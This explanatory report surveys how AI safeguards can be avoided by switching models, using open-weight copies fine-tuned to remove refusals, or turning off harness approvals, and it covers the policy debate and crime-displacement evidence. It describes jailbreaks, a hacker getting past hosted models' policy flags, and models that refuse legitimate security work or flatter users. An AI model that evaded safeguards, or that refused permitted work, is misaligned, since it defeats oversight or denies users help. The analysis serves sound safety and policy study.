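# Whether safety measures built for one AI system can be bypassed with cheaper or faster substitutes

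## What AI safety measures are attached to, and how a substitute avoids them

An AI safety measure, or safeguard, is something that a developer, company or government puts in place to keep an AI system from causing harm. For example, a developer may train a chatbot to refuse to help with a nerve agent, or an AI company may use software to monitor its own servers for signs of hacking. Some measures lie outside the AI system, such as the check a DNA manufacturer runs before shipping an order. The refusal is limited to one model, the monitoring to one company's customers, and the DNA check to the manufacturers that run it.

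A person can avoid an AI system's safety measure by using a substitute: another model, a modified copy or another way of working that does enough of the same job without the measure. A weaker model may be good enough for an easy task but useless for a hard one. Researchers therefore track the capability lag, which is the time between a model on a company's servers (a hosted model) reaching some ability and a model that anyone can download (an open-weight model) matching it. They also try to estimate marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools.

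### The layers of the AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers that make an AI system usable: chips, the trained model, the hosting service, and the software through which people use it. Authors divide it differently. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economic study of supply chains, treats it as a production line from minerals and electricity through chipmaking to the model and the cloud that serves it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists hardware, models, applications, security and governance as layers. The four layers above, plus the outside world where the harm occurs, are enough for locating safety measures.

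The lowest layer is the specialised chips on which companies train and run large models, and one measure here is location tracking. Around the start of December 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its technology to track its advanced chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which still had to pass. Tracking is mainly meant to keep the chips out of China, so it is a safety measure in the broad sense that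 it affects who can train and run strong models. Some Chinese firms already use a substitute, renting computing power from data centres abroad, where the chips are in permitted locations.

The next layer is the trained model, which consists largely of weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. Safeguards at this layer are called built-in because developers put them into the weights. The most familiar is refusal training, in which developers use examples and human ratings to adjust the weights until the model tends to decline harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step, adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks on their own model and then train it to resist them. Developers can also build in a safeguard by filtering some texts,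 such as those on dangerous biology, out of the training data, so that the model may never acquire knowledge it would otherwise have to refuse to share.

The hosting service, the company whose servers run the model, can add its own protections, called provider-side safeguards. The typical one is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Hosts also monitor accounts for patterns of abuse, check who their customers are, and ban some of them. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though the filters use extra computing power and some attacks get through. A host can also give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public version, an arrangement called trusted access. For example, a security firm might use such a model to search its own systems for flaws.

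A language model on its own only produces text. To edit files or send emails, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, permissions and instructions. One safety measure at this level is human approval, where the harness waits for a person to agree before the model acts. Another is a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the model away from the internet or from most of a computer's files.

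Finally, safety measures can be attached to the physical materials needed to carry out a design. Turning a design for a dangerous virus into a virus requires genetic material, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for it. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), summarises a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a genetic sequence) and verify the customer. This check applies whichever AI model the customer used, if any, so switching models does not avoid it. Some customers can still avoid it by switching suppliers. Privately funded buyers fall outside the policy, and ChinaTalk's *How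 the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* adds that customers could route orders through countries with laxer rules.

### Open-weight and hosted models

Whether users can avoid a safeguard at the hosting layer depends on who holds the model's weights. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers. Every request and answer passes through machines the provider controls, whether the user types into a chat window or writes a program that sends requests through an API.

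The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights as files that anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI runs ChatGPT as a hosted service, but in August 2025 it also released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to its help pages, it does not serve these two models in ChatGPT or through its API. Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers usually withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences.

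Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own data) without giving them the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 statement by a lab that publishes its own models, rates this service as riskier than ordinary API access but less risky than open release. The customer can change the model considerably, but the provider can still monitor usage, keep its guardrails and revoke access.

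Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run or retrain. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights. A person without the necessary equipment may well use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which can add classifiers and ban accounts like any other provider. However, a customer who dislikes those restrictions can look for the same model at another host.

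Hosting limits access to a model only while its weights stay secret. Stealing the weights would have the same effect as publishing them, and hosted models are on average more capable than those with published weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft.

### Defeating a measure and avoiding it

One of two ways past a safeguard is a jailbreak, which means prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. The user stays on the guarded system. Jailbreaks are common. Bengio and colleagues cite one initiative that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and they report that success rates have been falling but remain fairly high. Still, a jailbreak of a hosted model happens on the provider's servers, so the provider can notice it, train the model or the classifier against it, and close the account. The attacker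 then looks for a new weakness, and the cycle repeats.

Avoiding a safeguard differs from making it fail, because the safeguard still works for everyone who uses the system. Improving a classifier does not affect a person who has left, and the provider has no record of what that person did next. Displacement is the movement of blocked activity to another tool, place or method, and it can happen in three ways.

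The simplest substitute is another model. Suppose a carer asks a hosted chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and a classifier blocks the question because it resembles one about self-harm. The carer pastes it into a rival company's chatbot and gets an answer, which takes hardly any time and no skill in defeating safeguards. This can happen even when both chatbots have safeguards, if the two companies block different questions. New models keep giving users more substitutes. Some developers speed up their work by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and whoever trains the new model decides which safeguards to put around it.

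A modified copy differs in that someone has removed the safeguard from the model itself. A crime writer who is tired of refusals might download an open-weight model that a stranger has already retrained to stop refusing, and run it on a home computer without knowing anything about training. Tse and colleagues sort potential users by skill, from ordinary users up to well-resourced organisations. Their main point is that one capable team can strip out the safeguards and share the result for ordinary users to run, so the work of removal only has to be done once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data, for instance to answer customers' emails, can also weaken its refusals unintentionally.

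The third way is to choose a faster procedure that skips the measure, which requires no new model. For example, a programmer whose coding assistant asks for approval before every command might switch the approvals off after the fortieth request. The model, the host and the classifier stay the same, and only the measure in the harness is gone. People usually do this for convenience. Bengio and colleagues observe that having a human in the loop is often impractical because decisions come too quickly, and that a sandbox limits what a system can get done. Measures that slow work down or make a system less useful give even well-meaning people a reason to work without them.

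These ways of avoiding a measure call for different remedies. Stricter rules at one company don't apply to a rival's chatbot. If all hosting companies adopted the same rules, the carer could no longer avoid them by switching companies, but the crime writer would be unaffected. Neither change would affect the programmer, who never left the guarded service.

### What a developer loses by publishing the weights

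A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most provider-side safeguards on that model. It can publish a hosted model's weights later, but it cannot undo the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that determined attackers could retrain the models after release, and that the company could not then add mitigations or revoke access. Businesses that want the system-level protections of OpenAI's own products have to rebuild some of them themselves.

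A model's host can examine requests for signs of abuse and trace an incident to an account. Monitoring is the first safety measure lost when the model runs on other people's machines. Tse and colleagues write that its developer can then no longer observe what it is used for, and so may not learn that someone has removed the safeguards. Developers can ship a classifier with the weights, which helps against accidents and unskilled misuse, but the user can switch it off.

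A host can refuse or ban a customer, limit how many requests they send, or admit only vetted organisations. A developer that publishes a model file has none of these controls, because the file is available to everyone at once and there is no account to close.

When the provider of a hosted model fixes a fault after release, all users get the fix, whether or not they want it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but existing copies of the old one still work, and the people who prefer it for its faults are the least likely to update.

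Finally, developers lose the ability to withdraw a model once users have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

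In a larger case, on 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. According to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*, Anthropic had only hours to comply and switched the models off for all users because it could not reliably verify everyone's nationality in real time. More than 100 trusted companies and institutions got Mythos 5 back first, and the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. In the meantime, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 Access After Trump Administration Drops AI Controls*, Anthropic had trained an improved classifier that by its own account blocked the concerning behaviour in more than 99% of cases. Nobody could have carried out the order, justified or not, on a model whose weights were already on thousands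 of private computers.

"Permanently" needs some qualification. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and Bengio and colleagues consider removal from the large sharing platforms a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Removal does not stop anyone who already has a copy. Developers can also delay releasing the weights. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. After that, the only safeguards sure to accompany every new download were those in the weights, and how long those last depends on their tamper resistance, or how well they survive deliberate retraining.

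## Four views of what such measures achieve

Few people dispute that users can switch from a guarded model to an unguarded one, but views differ on how much this matters. One group would focus mainly on preparing society for the spread of dangerous abilities. Another defends strict safeguards on the leading hosted models because they gain time. Some researchers want protection on every capable model, including downloadable ones. Some critics think strict safeguards on hosted models can do more harm than good.

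Most of the recent argument is about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic described it as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. By September anyone could download Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which also had strong hacking abilities.

### Preparing for dangerous abilities to spread

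Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues for adaptation in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could soon make it much easier to hack a power grid or engineer a virus, and that somebody will try. But she rejects the usual conclusion that governments must keep models capable of this away from bad actors indefinitely.

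She reasons that policy can target either the most advanced models, which only a few organisations with enormous computing clusters can train, or one fixed ability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox. Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of reproducing any given ability falls fast. Toner writes that a task which needs a world-class cluster today will often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Terrorists need only the fixed ability, so a government trying to deny it to them would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to investigate anyone who owns a large plot of soil.

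Nuclear technology was easier to control than AI, but controlling it was still very difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says the controls required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and attributes what success they had to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

Toner proposes treating the capability lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders already know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could use it to train the operators of power and water systems, build the newest models into security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop broad-spectrum antivirals. She offers these ideas as sketches because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She also favours lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities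 earlier and keeping new models private for a while.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reaches a similar position from a criminal case. A hacker of modest skill broke into at least 14 companies using two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past all of them. Uren argues that this was possible because a security tester and a criminal send much the same requests, so a provider can't tell them apart without knowing the user's intent. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to secure computer systems instead, on the assumption that everyone will one day run a Mythos-class model at home. The case also gives his opponents some support, because the hacker used hosted models,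 where better safeguards might have stopped him.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, is more concerned with the downsides of banning open models. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published the week Mythos was announced, he argued that a country that stopped building open models would lose its influence over them while others kept building them. He roughly estimated that running an open model the size of Mythos would take about 100 high-end chips and cost some $10,000 a day, which well-funded attackers could afford but most teenagers could not. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by a later prediction that GLM-5.3 would bring more incidents but no sudden jump in harm, though he admitted he was nervous about it.

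Toner says that adaptation may fail. If several threats arrive within a few years, or if operators of critical infrastructure are very slow to change their practices, AI-aided attacks could do huge damage before the defences are ready. Her argument also covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### Buying time with safeguards on the leading models

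Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attach great importance to how long it takes for abilities like those of the best hosted models to become available without the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes this interval as preparation time, when defenders with access to the hosted models can act. In July 2026 AISI put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months.

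Anthropic's main example is Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's analysis of the Z.AI model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues wrote in late September that similarly capable models had now reached malicious actors, so the defenders' head start had lasted less than six months. The value of that head start depends on how many of the flaws were repaired in that time, since users are protected only once they install the fixes.

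Safeguards also work against people who never switch. Some misusers don't know how to run a large model themselves, or prefer the better, safeguarded one. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe adds that monitoring can deter even skilled attackers, because a hacker using a hosted model leaves a log of methods and targets that investigators may later read. He believes this risk helped limit criminal use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 gave attackers a private alternative in June 2026.

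The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine measures in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that one can catch what another misses and no single safeguard has to stop everyone. It also reports that sophisticated attackers still bypassed safeguards about half of the time when they had 10 attempts.

Anthropic has designed its safeguards partly around the existence of substitutes. When it put Claude Fable 5 back into service in the summer of 2026, it said its classifiers were meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. If many models can already find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find it too, so that somebody repairs it. The classifiers are also meant to block ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems and other plainly destructive uses, whatever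 other models can do.

The company applies the same reasoning to jailbreaks. Its draft severity scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If the first score is zero, the whole rating is zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By this measure, a safeguard loses value as substitutes improve, even if it works as well as before.

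Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards also hinder lawful users. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones slip through, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To soften the effect, Anthropic passes blocked requests to a weaker model. According to the launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, this model is Claude Opus 4.8, and users are told when it answers instead.

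*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, a February 2026 post, raises a more basic objection. It argues that nearly all the defences Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a long essay on AI risk assume that dangerous people do not have the weights. The post quotes a counterargument from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that hosted models will soon be so far ahead that whoever controls them can detect and stop an attack planned with an open one. The post's author doubts that this could happen without worldwide surveillance, which no country could set up alone or in time. If the author is right, a lead of a few months gives defenders time to prepare but not lasting control.

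### Protecting every capable model

Safeguards that only the leading companies apply don't cover substitutes, so another group wants to safeguard the substitutes themselves. Stephen Casper, lead author of the open-weight risk management paper used in the previous section, thinks open-weight models are very valuable and here to stay. They spread power more widely and make much safety research possible, but they have also already done harm. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper names nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, including images of children, as one of the first areas in which AI is having widespread and devastating effects.

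Casper's programme runs from before a model is trained to after it is released. Developers would first filter the training data, then train the model to resist tampering. Before release, testers with full access to the weights would try to remove the safeguards, because testing the unmodified model reveals little about what a determined user could turn it into. The developer could then release the model in stages, for instance by keeping some of its layers on a private server. After release, watermarks and similar methods would help investigators trace a modified copy to its origin.

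Casper is optimistic about filtering training data but reports very limited progress on tamper-resistant training. He also found that developers publish little consistent information about which of these measures they use, so outsiders have trouble linking a developer's choices to later harm.

The safety non-profit SaferAI has tried to measure how uneven the present protection is. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it. The difference in refusals was far larger than the difference in ability, since GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind. (A model that refuses almost everything in a security test would presumably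 also frustrate honest security testers.)

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" at all. He goes further than Casper, who looks for ways to release open models more safely. Both approaches would need wide adoption to succeed, because a single capable developer that skips the precautions gives everyone a substitute, which is the argument for requiring them by law. At the time of SaferAI's test, the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain hosted models, but it reportedly didn't cover open ones. A national law would still not cover developers abroad, and some of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

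### The case against strict guardrails

Critics of strict safeguards argue that defenders and attackers need the same skills. A company that wants to know whether criminals can break into its network hires people to try. Anthropic lists penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) as part of the daily work of security professionals, but it blocks both on Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. A criminal using a modified open-weight model faces no such block. On this view, a strict safeguard can do more harm than good because it weakens the defenders who comply with it.

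The critics' favourite example is from July 2026, when Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after a hosted model had refused to help. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, who publishes the AI newsletter The Batch, took it as proof that open models make cyberdefence easier. He compares a model to a hammer, because a manufacturer can do only so much to make either one safe and the outcome depends mostly on the person using it. He would therefore put more emphasis on responsible use, but he still thinks models should refuse requests for clearly criminal acts or for detailed directions to hurt someone.

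Saxe concludes from the arrival of GLM-5.2 that the best models should reach security teams and the companies that build their tools, even if some attackers get access as well. He complains that the authorities shut defenders out of Mythos, which ran on constantly monitored private servers, just as attackers gained a good model that nobody monitors. Wider access would improve security only if defenders make better use of the models than attackers do. Saxe's evidence is that defenders have so far used AI to repair newly discovered flaws much faster than attackers have exploited them.

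Others object to the concentration of power. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that limited releases and heavy guardrails could leave a few companies and US agencies in control. It also warns that keeping models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from fixing weak computer systems. When Fable 5 first came out in June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of its restrictions who argued that such concentration is a net negative for humanity because it slows scientific and technological progress.

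### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's response

The dispute spread through the industry in July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed such a ban on 24 July in his first post on X. He also shared an open letter, which had 77 signatories in an early count by PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The list later grew to more than 200, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Lambert's Interconnects AI, but Anthropic did not sign.

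*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by Microsoft, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified copies are hard to trace. Its signatories oppose prohibition mainly because attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and because closed models aren't necessarily safe. Someone may breach closed models, they may fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and reliance on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories ask the government to fund computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models.

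Much of this rests on a comparison with open-source software, in which many people can find and repair faults. The comparison fails for deliberate misuse, because people install a software fix to protect themselves, but someone who wants help with an attack has no reason to install a safer model. The letter also does not oppose provider-side safeguards. OpenAI and Google, which both signed it, sell hosted models with safeguards, and by signing they committed only to keeping open weights legal.

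Amodei answered three days later. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he says the company has never called for a ban and calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. His greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build stronger AI than the United States has. He argues that publishing weights makes no difference to that danger, and that the worst case may be a secret model that only an army uses. His second fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may well add to these risks, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

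Amodei recommends three other measures. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American lead. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. These tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree to some of them because it too has reason to fear biological weapons.

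Amodei accepts the signatories' points about competition and customers' control. He mainly disputes that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and gives biology as the counterexample. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when all goes well. This is a strong reason not to generalise from software, where a fix can go out within days. He does not claim to know whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in each field, and wants testing to settle it.

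Each side suspected the other's motives. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, said that open weights compete with Anthropic's business strategy, according to The Next Web. The signatories have financial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and several others earn money by hosting those models.

### Where the views are compatible

People who appear to be on opposite sides of this debate often recommend the same things. Toner considers it valuable that companies keep their newest models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, and Lambert calls the delay "a total blessing". AISI ends its study of the lag by repeating official advice to improve basic security and use AI in defence. A government could follow all of them by supporting a short delay and using the time for repairs. Toner and the advocates of nonproliferation disagree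 mostly about how long the delay should last, and she suspects that many of them only want a year or two.

Anthropic has also moved towards its critics on some points. It tries not to block vulnerability searches that other models can already do, and its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes narrowing the biology classifier so that far fewer harmless requests trigger it. Trusted access would go further, if a provider could reliably recognise honest security professionals. Amodei's proposal to test every capable model is close to what Casper and SaferAI want, and even Lambert is open to monitoring particular dangerous abilities in open models and regulating them if necessary.

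These views still conflict over whether a developer should publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking. Papadatos says no, while Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Saxe and Anthropic would also make very different choices about how many honest requests a provider should block to stop one dangerous one.

### The questions on which they part

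Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact, and the answers may differ between hacking and biology.

- How long is the capability lag? Adaptation and strict safeguards both depend on it. A few months may be enough to repair important software, but not to develop a vaccine.
- Do people who intend harm actually switch? If most of them stay with familiar hosted models, provider-side safeguards protect a great deal. If the most dangerous ones leave first, the safeguards mainly stop amateurs.
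- What do strict safeguards cost lawful users? The critics need to show more than annoyance: that blocked requests delay important defensive work, or that honest users move to less guarded models in significant numbers.
- How durable are built-in safeguards? Casper's programme needs them to survive deliberate retraining, at least for long enough to make removal expensive.
- Can safety tools move from one model to another? Protecting every capable model would be much cheaper if developers could reuse the same classifiers, monitors and tests. Mistral, a French developer, has already released a small open-weight classifier for screening text and images.
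- Do speed and price push safeguards aside? In AISI's tests, tasks that both models could reliably solve cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. At such prices many users would have a reason to switch even if they had never met a refusal.
- Are there points that no substitute avoids? Amodei looks for one in the chips needed to train leading models, and Toner includes DNA screening among her defences. If such points exist, a safety measure there could work whichever model a person chose.

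## How much protection remains when a substitute exists

A safeguard on one model prevents only the harm that people cannot do by other means. If a would-be fraudster can get equally good help elsewhere, blocking the request does little to reduce fraud. Estimating how much protection a safeguard provides requires knowing how good the alternatives are and how many people would turn to them.

### Marginal risk

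*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. Even if its answers look alarming, a model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds almost no marginal risk.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete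 in six.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" includes two trial analyses of the marginal risk of open models. It rated the risk as low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had automated tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. It rated the risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had existed for decades, but a fine-tuned open model let people without any expertise make such images of a specific person, sometimes on a phone. The low rating assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. That was reasonable in early 2024, but models such as Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 have since put it in doubt.

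The result also depends on the baseline, the situation with which the analyst compares the new model. A model that looks dangerous compared with a search engine may look harmless compared with a rival's model from last month. Kapoor and colleagues allow baselines other than the present state of the world, such as one where the developer offers the same model only through its own servers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that such comparisons can mislead because they require a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

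### A simple model of switching

Suppose N people want to misuse AI. Each would do harm h1 with a strong model that has no safeguards, h0 with the best available substitute, and hb without AI. The strong model's provider then adds a perfect safeguard, which blocks all misuse of that model. A share s of the N people switch to the substitute, and the rest continue without AI.

Without the safeguard, the total harm is N × h1. With it, the people who stay do harm hb each and those who switch do h0 each. The safeguard therefore prevents

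N[(1 − s)(h1 − hb) + s(h1 − h0)].

The first term is the harm prevented among people who stay with the strong model, and the second is the harm prevented among people who switch to the substitute. The second term is positive whenever the substitute is worse.

As an example with invented numbers, let N = 100, h1 = 10 and hb = 2. A perfect safeguard would then prevent 800 units of harm if no substitute existed.

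| Share who switch (s) | Harm with the substitute (h0) | Harm prevented | Part of the preventable 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 800 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 7 | 500 | 62.5% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 320 | 40% |
| 1 | 7 | 300 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The safeguard is worthless only in the last row, where everyone switches and the substitute is as good as the original. If everyone switches but the substitute is weaker, the safeguard still prevents 300 units. If the substitute is just as good but 40 people never switch, it prevents 320.

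Substitutes remove a fraction of the protection equal to s × (h0 − hb)/(h1 − hb). This is the share who switch multiplied by the quality of the substitute, on a scale from 0 (no better than no AI) to 1 (as good as the strong model). In the second row, it is 0.6 × 5/8, or 37.5%. Because the two factors are multiplied, most of the protection remains if either one is low.

The model leaves out time. If the harms are yearly totals and the substitute appears only after six months, the safeguard prevents 400 units in the first half of the year and 250 in the second, so delaying the substitute also prevents harm. The model also assumes that people either switch completely or not at all, though many would presumably use the substitute only for requests that the guarded model blocks. Using a guarded and an unguarded model together can also do more harm than using the substitute alone, in which case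 h0 is too low. Real safeguards also sometimes fail. If this one failed for a quarter of the people who stay, the harm prevented among them would fall from 320 units to 240.

### What happens when police block a crime

Criminologists call such switching displacement, and they have studied it for decades because critics often say that crime prevention merely moves crime elsewhere. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing the immediate circumstances to make a crime harder or less rewarding. They found that displacement was the exception and that, when it did occur, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime that the measure had achieved.

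The evaluations contained 572 checks for side effects, since many looked for several kinds. Evaluators observed displacement in 26% of these checks. In 27% they observed the opposite, a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell in places or among targets the measure did not cover. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the figures down by type. Movement to another place, by far the most studied type, appeared in 23% of 272 checks. Movement to another method, the type closest to changing AI models, appeared in 22%, but only 49 checks looked for it.

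These percentages give the share of checks in which some displacement appeared, not the share of offenders who moved, so they are not estimates of s. They may also be too low, because evaluators would miss offenders who move to areas without data or to crimes that victims seldom report.

Later reviews agree with Guerette and Bowers about crime moving from one place to another. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, covered 65 studies of extra policing in small high-crime areas, 27 of them randomised experiments. Of the 78 tests in these studies, 62 found a noteworthy reduction in crime or disorder. Nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer, although Braga and colleagues mention one recent study with modest displacement. A review of larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*,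 identified 43 non-randomised studies and also concluded that displacement was uncommon.

The reasons matter more for AI than the percentages. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists motivation, familiarity and opportunity as the main factors in whether offenders switch to another target or method. A casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security. Even determined offenders need time to scout unfamiliar streets or learn a new method, and drug dealers may find that rivals already control the next corner. Some offenders also overestimate how far a measure reaches, which helps explain the diffusion of benefits.

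Most of these obstacles are much smaller for software. People don't have to travel further to get an open-weight model than to use a hosted one, and copying it doesn't reduce the supply for others. Tse and colleagues point out that only one team needs the skill to remove the safeguards. Someone refused by one chatbot may assume that the others will refuse too, but can check in a minute. People still have to know that a suitable substitute exists, have the equipment or money to run it, and care enough to bother.

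Illegal online services are a closer comparison than street crime. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used Bitcoin records to follow users after 24 unexpected closures of markets for drugs, stolen cards and other illicit goods. Police raided some of the markets, and administrators ran off with the money in others. Total trade recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three. Within five days, the number of users active on another market had reached 85% of the number who would normally have returned to the old one. On average, about two thirds of those who moved went to the same market, usually the one with the most trade.

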